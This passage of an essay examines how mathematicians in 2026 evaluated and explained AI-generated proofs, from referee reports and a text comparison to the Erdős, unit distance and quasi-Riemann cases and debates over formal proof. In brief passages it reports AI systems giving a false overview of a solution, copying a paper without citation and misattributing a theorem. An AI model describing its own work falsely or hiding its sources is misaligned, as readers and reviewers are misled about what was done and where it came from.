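Several correct solutions had the weaknesses that Cohn describes. On a problem about lattices (regular grids of points), ChatGPT followed the same general strategy as the human authors, but one referee described its solution as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The UCLA harness also solved this problem, but a referee found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. All the referees still judged both solutions correct and complete.

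The most impressive solution in the batch had a milder version of the same problem. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, answered a question about random processes with a new argument, different from the human one. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, but they thought it should have explained why its key lemma mattered before proving it.

Referees also criticized the solutions' overviews, lack of figures and treatment of earlier work. One referee called a correct solution's description of its strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". None of the solutions to a geometry problem about paper Möbius bands included a figure, although the referees considered figures necessary. The referees also found that these solutions followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. One solution adapted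 parts of the paper line by line, down to the labels, without citing it, so a reader who did not know the paper could not have told from the solution where the ideas came from.

Some of the writing was good. Referees thought ChatGPT's exposition of a problem in computability theory was perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human solution. One referee described a ProofCouncil solution in topology as "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician".

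The comparison with human writing was informal, however. The referees knew they were reading AI solutions, so their expectations may have influenced their remarks about style. The human solutions had already been refereed once, and some authors had then revised them, whereas each AI system had one attempt. The prompt for ChatGPT specified a complete and rigorous proof organised into lemmas. It did not mention an overview or an explanation of the main idea, and requesting these might have produced more readable solutions.

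### A comparison of texts on eleven problems

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, September 2026) statistically compares AI and human texts on 11 problems on which AI had reported a solution or substantial progress, including the breakdown of the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations. Ding matched AI accounts with human papers of similar length on the same problem, using 58 human papers to make 31 comparisons.

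A computer program scored each text on six measures. For five of them, Ding trained it on contrasting groups of papers. To measure how much a text explained its methods, for example, the program learned to tell methods papers from announcements of results by their words and phrases, then estimated how closely a new text resembled the methods papers. The sixth measure, links between fields, used features such as the mix of mathematical areas a text mentions.

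The table gives the average differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the human papers on the same problem varied. A positive number means the AI accounts scored higher. The intervals show the uncertainty in each estimate.

| Measure | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
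| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |

The human papers focused more on methods, limits and further questions, which help other mathematicians build on a result, while the AI accounts focused more on settling the problem and connecting fields. The difference in generality was too small to distinguish from zero. All six differences kept the same direction when Ding left out any one problem.

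These differences may not all come from AI, though. The human papers were earlier work on problems that AI systems later reported solving or advancing, and presumably most left the main question open. Authors in that position naturally claim less and ask more further questions. It is less clear that this explains why the AI accounts said so much less about methods, the result most relevant to Tao's complaint.

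Some of the evidence is also weak. The AI accounts came from only a few sources, and people may have helped to write some of them. The main comparison used structured summaries of the AI work, because Ding had complete AI texts for only five problems. The differences in those five were in the same direction as in the main comparison. But the scores depend on how a text presents its mathematics, so a text could score well on methods even if nobody can follow its explanation.

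### Whether AI can explain the proof instead

Tao expected AI exposition to improve, and First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, was a chance to check. Five systems attempted ten new problems, and about thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with solutions scoring at least 0.5 counted as correct.

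The systems had become better at solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved in June, and an updated ProofCouncil solved nine. Citations had also improved, although the referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. But First Proof (2026) still called exposition "generally weak". Even for ProofCouncil, the top system, a third of the responses had negative average scores for exposition. The June batch used different problems and had no separate exposition scores, so comparing the two batches can't show whether the writing had improved at all.

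Exposition probably improves more slowly because it has no equivalent of a proof checker. Tao calls it a "fuzzier" target, and First Proof had to bring thirty experts together for two days to judge exposition.

A strong objection is that a proof may not need to be well written if readers can ask an AI model about it. A good conversation can adapt to the reader in ways a paper cannot. Thurston's topologists and analysts, for example, needed different explanations of the same proof, and a model could in principle give both groups theirs, as often as they liked.

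Mathematicians already use models in this way. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité finds them useful for explaining unfamiliar mathematics, among other tasks, but writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they "still need considerable supervision". When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find mistakes in it and then reads it critically. Their objections often save time, but if they find no mistakes, the argument may still be wrong, because models may share the same errors.

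An AI explanation can be wrong even when it accompanies Lean proofs, as a small example from November shows. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a book on random waves, has a Lean companion with text by a Claude model. The author had one of OpenAI's models check the companion's references to the book, and it found seven major problems with the companion's descriptions and quotations. After corrections, a second check found two more, because some of the changes had not been made in every description. The companion passed the third check.

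The three checks took about 25 minutes in total, so AI can also repair explanations quickly. But the first check covered only a sample of the references, and the other two covered only the corrections. The author's records of these checks don't show whether the companion helped anyone understand the proofs.

AI-assisted explanations can also stop before the hard part. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that the first guides to the Riemann proof did this. Rubinstein acknowledged it in his guide, so readers knew where the explanation ended. ChatGPT gave no such warning in First Proof's second batch, when it attributed the key theorem for one problem to an earlier paper that did not contain it. The referees noticed, partly because they knew the literature.

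Readers who most need an explanation are usually the least able to tell when it is wrong. In another failed solution from the second batch, ChatGPT misquoted a known result at the central step, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. Formal verification would catch such an error, but it would not catch a false overview of a correct solution, like the one the referees found.

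Even an accurate explanation may not be enough for a reader to understand a proof deeply. Cohn argues that people can't gain a deep understanding by passively absorbing what a teacher or book says, and have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. A reader who questions an AI model does some of that work, but one who asks it for help at every difficulty may avoid the kind of struggle that taught Tao how Bourgain thought.

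Neither First Proof nor Ding tested how much readers learn. First Proof's referees were already experts, and they judged the solutions without having to use the ideas afterwards. A more direct test would be to give some students an AI explanation of a proof and others a human one, then give them all a new problem that requires the same idea.

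## AI proofs that experts have come to understand

In 2026, mathematicians rewrote several AI proofs that were hard to learn from, often within weeks. Their work is the main evidence against treating Tao's warning as a general rule.

### Erdős Problem 728

In January 2026 an AI system produced a proof for Erdős Problem #728 that at first existed only as Lean code. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Nat Sothanaphan (2026) describes the problem as the first on the Erdős website that people regard as fully solved by AI on its own.

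The problem concerns factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. If *a* + *b* is at most *n*, then *a*! × *b*! always divides *n*!. If *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *k*, then *a*! × *b*! may not divide *n*!, but it may still divide *n*! × *k*!. The problem asks how large *k* can be with *a*! × *b*! dividing *n*! × *k*!. For example, if *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6, then *k* = 1, and 4! × 3! = 144 divides 6! × 1! = 720. To rule out easy answers, *a* and *b* must stay below a fixed fraction of *n*. The AI proof shows that *k* can be roughly any fixed multiple of ln *n*, for infinitely many values of *n*.

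Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January that combined an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. The website had stated the problem vaguely, and other users concluded that Barreto's version solved only part of what Erdős meant. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument, and Aristotle finished a formal proof of the full result on 6 January. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again that day to simplify the code.

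Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from the simplified code. The version dated 27 January has 14 lemmas in its main argument and a table that matches them to the Lean file. ChatGPT wrote a large part of the text, but Sothanaphan rewrote much of it and checked everything by hand, as carefully as he would check his own work before submitting it to a journal.

His account makes the strategy easy to see. If *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, the question becomes whether the number of ways to choose *k* objects from *m* + *k* divides the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. In the example above, *m* is 3 and *k* is 1, and 4 divides 20. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m* has one factor of a prime *p* for every carry when we add *m* to itself in base *p*. In base 2, 3 is written as 11, and adding 11 to itself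 takes two carries, so 20 = 2 × 2 × 5 has two factors of 2.

The proof therefore needs a number *m* that produces many carries for every small prime. Large digits cause carries, and between a third and a half of the digits in a typical number are large. A number can still fail if it has unusually few large digits or if an unusually high power of some prime divides one of the *k* numbers after it. The proof counts the failures between *M* and 2*M* and shows that, when *M* is large, some numbers in that range do not fail.

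Once people could read the argument, they found ways to extend it. Tao noticed that the counting allowed a much larger *k*, one that grows faster than any multiple of ln *n*. The number theorist Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used a similar strategy, told the website's users on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by extending his own method, and he soon wrote it up. AI systems solved two more Erdős problems, 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January. People then noticed that modified versions of the same argument settle both, and Sothanaphan stated a general theorem that covers all three problems. Three separate Lean certificates would not have shown how closely the problems were related.

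This case shows that mathematicians can recover an explanation from code alone. But the theorem is modest and its proof is short, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen with a major result.

The code can also contain ideas that the accompanying text lacks. ChatGPT drafted a proof for *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), and Aristotle formalized it in Lean. The paper recounts that its human authors later found a mistake in the draft, where a function that was supposed to give different outputs for different inputs did not always do so. This puzzled them, because Lean had already accepted the proof. They translated the code back into ordinary mathematics and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked, which they then used in the paper.

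### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 have four such pairs. Erdős got more pairs per point from a large grid of whole-number points by choosing its scale carefully. A point far from the edge has only four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 neighbours one unit away.

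With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do substantially better. This would mean that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, every large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^1.01 unit distances.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, without human help, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the writing. Nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Jacob Tsimerman, had received the proof beforehand. At about the time of the announcement, they published a shorter version with comments from each mathematician. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) call their version "human-digested".

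#### How the construction works

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is √−1. In this system, 5 factors into 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which lies one unit from 0, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. A set has many unit distances if many such steps exist and most of them lead from one point of the set to another.

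Erdős obtained more steps by using more primes. The AI model instead kept the set of primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more factors. The extra factors produce so many steps that the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1.

Alon and colleagues organise the proof around two lemmas. One turns a number system with many steps of length 1 into a set of points in the plane with many unit distances. The other shows that there are enough steps. It sorts products of the prime factors into classes, and because there are far more products than classes, many must share a class. Comparing two products from the same class gives a step of length 1. The proof also needs an endless supply of suitable number systems, called a class field tower. Number theorists had known how to build such towers for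 decades.

#### What the mathematicians changed

The model used many primes and had to balance their number against the complexity of the number systems. After reading its proof, Will Sawin realised that a single prime would be enough if one took high powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues also chose a kind of tower that is simpler to write about. They could not tell why the model had used another kind, though its recorded reasoning includes a line about possible "nuisances". They call part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, because earlier papers contained a stronger result that would have made it easier.

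Their complete argument takes a few pages if the reader has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. A formal proof is much longer. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines and another of about 33,000, and both assume two older theorems without proving them. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought checking had gone relatively smoothly because the human version was short. He suspected that people would have been less willing to check a longer argument in detail.

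#### What the explanation added

The short proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised it to about 1.014, as *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reported on 27 May. This rules out the bound *n*^1.01 in the example above. The best known upper limit is still *n*^(4/3), so the true answer remains unknown. By June people were refining Sawin's calculation, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

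Sawin also explained why human experts had probably missed the idea. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and use more and more of its points. This gives about the same count whichever system one chooses, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of them. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity, without finding one. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

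Sawin then tried the method on two related problems, counting distinct distances in the plane and counting unit distances in three dimensions, and described serious obstacles in both. Tao finds that AI proofs lack this sort of information about failed routes, which in this case people supplied afterward.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory has more to offer the subject than they had suspected. But it introduces no powerful geometric tools, which Bloom thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

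### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

A harder test came in October with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number less than 1. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, because it leaves open where the zeros lie between ½ and that number. OpenAI's preprints of 30 September and 5 October proved it with limits of 7/8 and 11/12. In the estimated count of primes up to a trillion, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of very roughly 32 billion, compared with about one million under the full hypothesis.

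The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that "the vast majority" of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker bound. He was speaking to Konstantin Kakaes for Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published 13 days after OpenAI released the proofs. According to the article, human experts had "unpacked" this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

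Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn were unusually well placed to do so, because the proof relies partly on techniques they had pioneered. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts.

On 23 October, Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but was still reviewing the proof and its sources with colleagues. They wanted to find out "what makes the model's arguments work" and how far the method could go. So after two and a half weeks, experts could identify the main ideas and their origins but could not yet explain why they worked so well together.

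#### A shorter proof with a weaker bound

In November, XinHang Ji (2026) set out to give a shorter and more readable proof in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)*. The limit in Ji's theorem is 599/600, much worse than 7/8. For primes up to a trillion, it allows an error of around 950 billion, which is no use in practice. But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only some limit below 1, so 599/600 is enough.

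Ji's proof estimates one sum in two ways. The first calculation shows that the whole sum is small. The second splits the sum into a main term and remainders, and shows that the remainders are also small, so the main term must be small. A zero with a real part above 599/600 would make the main term too large, so no such zero can exist.

Ji's proof is shorter mainly because of three choices. OpenAI's proof works in a number system that contains √−3 and uses cubic Gauss sums, which are finite sums built from cube roots of 1. Ji instead uses the numbers *a* + *bi* and fourth roots of 1, and picks a version of the sums in which several awkward terms vanish. Ji also takes a key estimate about zeros from a published paper instead of deriving it, and proves the result for a single function, whereas OpenAI's proof covers a large family.

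#### Extensions and small improvements

Other follow-up papers appeared within days, but some are weaker evidence of understanding. On 12 October Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, lowered the limit from 7/8 (0.875) to about 0.87496. Sang (2026), in *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, then reached 0.8748867. Sang's theorem assumes several of OpenAI's results, including the limit of 7/8. This work takes skill, but someone can tune the numbers in a method without knowing why the method works.

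Also on 12 October, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) announced a similar theorem for the zeta functions of all number fields, a large class of number systems. The paper followed the strategy of another recent paper, and the AI system AxiomProver generated the proofs and verified them in Lean. Like Axiom's later extension of the full Riemann hypothesis, this generalisation is little evidence that any person had understood the original argument.

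Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded all these limits on 20 November. The effort to understand the method was still useful, since the same techniques may apply to functions that his theorem does not cover.

### Half an hour on the telephone

The mathematicians who explained the Erdős, unit distance and quasi-Riemann results had no human author to ask, but Tao had one when he wanted, in September, to understand a result about the Euler equations. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used AI heavily to show that these equations can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. They also had a formal proof in Lean.

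Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, recounts that the mathematicians began with what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They spent several weeks working to make it readable, but outside events forced them to release it before they had finished. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

Tao then published a summary. The construction starts with a smooth flow driven by a smooth force. Alpöge and Buckmaster add a small, rapid ripple that makes the flow rougher near a chosen moment but hardly changes the force needed to drive the flow. They repeat this with finer and finer ripples. In the limit, the flow breaks down at that moment, while the force stays smooth.

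This strategy came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which must have made the call easier to follow. Tao said he still needed to work through more of the argument, probably with a blackboard and AI tools. But in half an hour he had learned the proof's aim and why it might succeed, which is what he finds hardest to get from AI-written papers.

### Results in computer science and physics

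Several other AI results that autumn quickly attracted people who could simplify or assess them. In October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. According to Lance Fortnow, other researchers had simpler proofs within days.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified a proof from an internal Anthropic model and strengthened its result before publishing it, Vassilevska Williams said. The proof gives slightly faster methods for finding three numbers that add up to zero and for finding the shortest paths in a network. Many computer scientists had thought such speedups were impossible.

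In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much of an advantage quantum computers can have on certain problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had also read and understood it. A committee of five experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a rigorous definition in four dimensions. The committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof depends on, so its members must have understood the argument well enough to recognise where its ideas came from.

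### How a machine proof becomes a human one

Mathematicians usually begin by looking for the proof's strategy, using whatever clues they have. For the unit distance proof, they had a record of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar found that the model mostly tried to build a counterexample, moved quickly through many ideas, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. For Problem 728, the Lean file contained descriptive names such as `lemma_forced_carries_smallp`, from which a reader can tell that the lemma is about carries and small primes. Such names give readers a place to start, though they don't explain the proof.

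Once experts know the strategy, they can separate the new steps from the standard ones. A proof that seems to need expertise in several fields may contain only one or two unfamiliar steps, with the rest in textbooks. Isolating the new steps also shows what remains to be explained. Holtz (2026) does this for the full Riemann hypothesis in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, and states that the paper does not derive one essential bound.

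The next job is to remove unnecessary steps. Aristotle's proof of Problem 728 uses a lemma about how evenly remainders are spread, but Sothanaphan found that a simpler counting lemma was enough. He kept the unneeded lemma in his account only so that readers could match the account to the code. Such cuts take judgement, because a step that looks redundant may be needed for the method to work in other cases.

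Sometimes it is better to keep a theorem but replace its proof. In the summer, an internal version of Claude proved that more than 67.25 per cent of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½ and are not repeated. Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, verified the argument. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) calls the proof technically intricate and says its main mechanism is "not immediately transparent".

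Claude's proof represents the problem with large matrices, which are tables of numbers, and combines several facts about them. Lamzouri replaces this framework with a single inequality that leads directly to Hugh Montgomery's theorem about how the zeros are spaced. Lamzouri's proof is shorter, and number theorists who know Montgomery's theorem can see at once why it works.

Lamzouri's paper appeared on 2 September, very soon after the AI proof. Amir Moradifam (2026) suggests in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI may make mathematicians less like builders and more like interpreters, who try to extract meaning from proofs they did not construct. But Lamzouri and Ji built a good deal themselves. They learned from the AI proofs that a theorem was true and roughly which tools might prove it, and then found their own proofs.

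### What makes a proof explainable

The cases with the best-documented histories compare as follows.

| Result | Form in which it arrived | Time until people could explain it | Known methods behind it | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 728 | Lean code | Three weeks at most | Counting carries | None |
| Unit distance conjecture | Written proof, edited by people | By about the time of the announcement; experts had seen the proof beforehand | Class field towers | None |
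| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Two papers, with Lean code | Two weeks for the main ideas; a shorter proof in November | Gauss sums | None |
| Forced Euler equations | Rough drafts and Lean code | Several weeks of rewriting | Adding finer and finer ripples | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

A human author evidently helps experts understand a proof but is not essential. When a proof had no human author, specialists who knew the methods took on that role. Pomerance could recognise the argument for Problem 728, and Dunn the one for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because each argument was close to his own work.

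The length that matters in a proof is how much remains after a specialist removes everything they already know. The length of the code is a poor guide to this. Thousands of lines of Lean about unit distances, for example, correspond to a few pages for someone who knows number theory.

In his comments on the unit distance proof, Gowers defines the difficulty of a proof as roughly the length of the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, an expert might only need to be told to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers says he is "speculating wildly", and a few more hints might be necessary. He guesses that the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances would be considerably longer, because the proof brought several surprising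 ideas into the subject.

Gowers's measure of how hard a proof is to find also fits how hard it is to explain. If experts can rebuild a proof from a few hints, someone who knows those hints can convey it in a short conversation. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who studied the AI proof on the unit distance conjecture had met a month earlier and spent as long looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. The proof was within their reach, which is also why they could understand it so quickly.

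This evidence is limited because AI systems may have started with problems whose solutions combine known ideas in unexpected ways, which are the easiest to explain afterwards. In May, Gowers expected AI to soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had seemed. Their proofs might need much longer lists of hints. The Riemann hypothesis proof also relies mostly on known mathematics, but it combines so much of it that no one had fully explained the proof by early December.

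The examples are also a biased sample. People write about a proof when they have understood it, and journalists report on famous problems, so explained proofs are far more visible than unexplained ones. Wood similarly warns that one can't tell from a single success how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

Like the Riemann hypothesis proof, the successful cases received a great deal of attention. Nine mathematicians, two of them now Fields medallists, wrote about the unit distance proof. Sothanaphan thanks eight forum participants for their help with Problem 728, a much smaller result that attracted interest largely because it was the first of its kind.

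## Whether a proof no one can explain counts as a proof

By the end of November 2026, mathematicians were confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but none of them could fully explain why. They disagree about whether the code that gave them this confidence is already a proof. Mathematicians have argued about this kind of question for fifty years, since a computer first helped settle a famous conjecture.

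### Earlier proofs that people could not read in full

In their 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, Appel and Haken suppose that some map needs five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. Such a map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country with one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the country.

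Appel and Haken listed 1,936 arrangements of countries, later cut to 1,476, and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to rule out every arrangement with more elaborate versions of the argument about three neighbours, which proved that no such map exists.

People could follow this plan and say exactly what the computer was testing, but it did far too many calculations for them to repeat by hand. In the 1990s Robin Thomas and three colleagues found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer. Even so, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

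In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be convincing, formalizable and surveyable. He called a proof surveyable if mathematicians could go through the whole argument and check it. The four-colour proof was convincing, and someone could in principle write it in a formal language, but nobody could survey it. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted it had changed the meaning of "proof", because part of the evidence came from running a machine, much as in an experiment.

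Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects surveyability with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought a proof could be long and difficult but people had to be able to recognise and reproduce it. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the debate over the four-colour theorem, and argue that some of the supposed problems disappear if one applies the distinction differently.

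Tymoczko also imagined a Martian mathematician, Simon, whose results had always turned out to be right. Eventually the other Martians accepted "Simon says" as a justification in place of an argument. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although people had better reasons to trust the computer. If Claude had merely announced that the Riemann hypothesis is true, anyone who believed it would have been trusting Claude as the Martians trusted Simon. The story fits Alpöge's Lean code less well, because anyone can check the code without trusting Claude.

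In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a much longer computer proof. It concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5². They asked whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The researchers reduced the search to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer eliminated in about two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes. The researchers could explain their method, but a search through cases does not show why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

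The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was hard to survey even though people wrote it without any such search. It fills well over 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, although one large part was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. In the meantime, mathematicians cited the theorem despite the gap, which a proof assistant would have exposed.

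An argument does not count as a proof just because its author is confident that he understands it. Mochizuki says he understands his claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, and he has tried to explain it. He posted it in 2012 in four papers totaling about 500 pages. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto in 2018 and reported a serious gap at a central step. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021, but most number theorists still could not follow the argument at the disputed step.

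In the four-colour and Pythagorean proofs, people knew the strategy and were unable only to check all the cases themselves. The Riemann proof is harder to defend this way. Rubinstein ran an independent kernel on it, which checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. Many of them rebuild established theory, but they are not cases of a single type that someone could describe in a sentence. The reason the main inequality holds is somewhere among them, so anyone who doesn't read them misses new ideas as well as routine work.

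### A proof without a reader

On the formal view, a valid derivation is a proof whether or not anyone has read it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces this view to David Hilbert's definition of a proof from about a century ago. Under that definition, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". For example, "12 is even" follows from "12 is a multiple of 4" and "if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even".

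The main advantage of this definition is that it doesn't mention a reader. If someone had to understand a proof for it to count, Alpöge's code might not be a proof in November but become one a year later, even though the code hadn't changed. It could stop being one when the last person who understood it died. We would also have to decide whose understanding counts, since most mathematicians can't follow most research outside their own field.

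In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities likewise called Alpöge's code a proof and congratulated him on it. They mentioned explanation only in the last line, where they looked forward to separate work by other people that will "help explain the new ideas".

Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, thinks the idea that mathematics follows Hilbert's definition was always a "convenient lie". He knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system. If a proof had to be written that way to count, journals would have published almost none.

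As De Toffoli and Duede describe, defenders of the formal view typically reply that an ordinary proof establishes its theorem because someone could, in principle, expand it into a formal one. By that standard, Alpöge has supplied the complete formal proof that most authors leave to the reader.

Nesterov also points out that people already take the formal view of computer programs. A neural network that beats grandmasters at chess counts as a program because it runs, even though nobody can tell from its numbers what chess insight produces the moves. But the moves alone are enough only for people who use the program to win games. Many mathematicians are more like a player who wants to improve and therefore needs to know the reasons for the moves.

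The mathematician and philosopher Yehuda Rav made a related objection in a 1999 essay that Enayat discusses. Rav distinguished proofs from formal derivations because proofs also contain methods, constructions, strategies and links to other problems. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any problem a mathematician typed into it, but the mathematician would not learn how to reach the answer.

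A Lean proof falls between PYTHIAGORA's answers and Rav's idea of a proof. It contains a complete argument, so it must also contain the methods, but people still have to extract them.

### Verified but incomplete

Tao wrote in August that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". "Incomplete" is a moderate word, since it means only that work remains, and an incomplete proof can still establish its theorem beyond reasonable doubt.

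A supporter of the formal view might agree that explanation is valuable but ask why it should be part of the proof. One answer is that an unexplained solution can do harm, because it may use up a problem before anyone has learned from it. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example on Mastodon on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, so a proof that the equations always behave well, or an example where they break down, would not radically change their work. Tao argued that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances".

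The harm is hard to measure, and the unit distance proof shows that it is not inevitable. But if mathematicians treat a problem as finished once the checker accepts an answer, they have less reason to look for the ideas behind it, which is why someone might want to withhold the word "complete".

Tao uses the word "proof" even for results that people don't understand. On 20 November he called Alpöge's code a "Lean-only proof". Aaronson also called it a proof, but wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves".

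Tao's standard is less clear about what an explanation has to include. Heule, Kullmann and Marek could give an excellent talk on their 200-terabyte proof and answer questions about every part of the method, but nobody could tell the audience what is special about 7,825. Tao's standard requires that someone be able to explain the argument, and Thomas's remark about the four-colour theorem suggests that mathematicians may also want an explanation of why the conclusion is true.

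Saying that no human "can" explain a proof is also ambiguous. On the day Alpöge released his code, nobody could have fully explained the proof, but nobody had yet had time to study it. If Tao means that no one can explain a proof at present, it is only temporarily incomplete, which fits his description of digestion as a process. If he means that no one ever could, we may never be able to call a proof incomplete with confidence.

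### Two notions of proof

In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a valid derivation that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share with other experts and use to make further progress. They call a proof genuine only if it is both.

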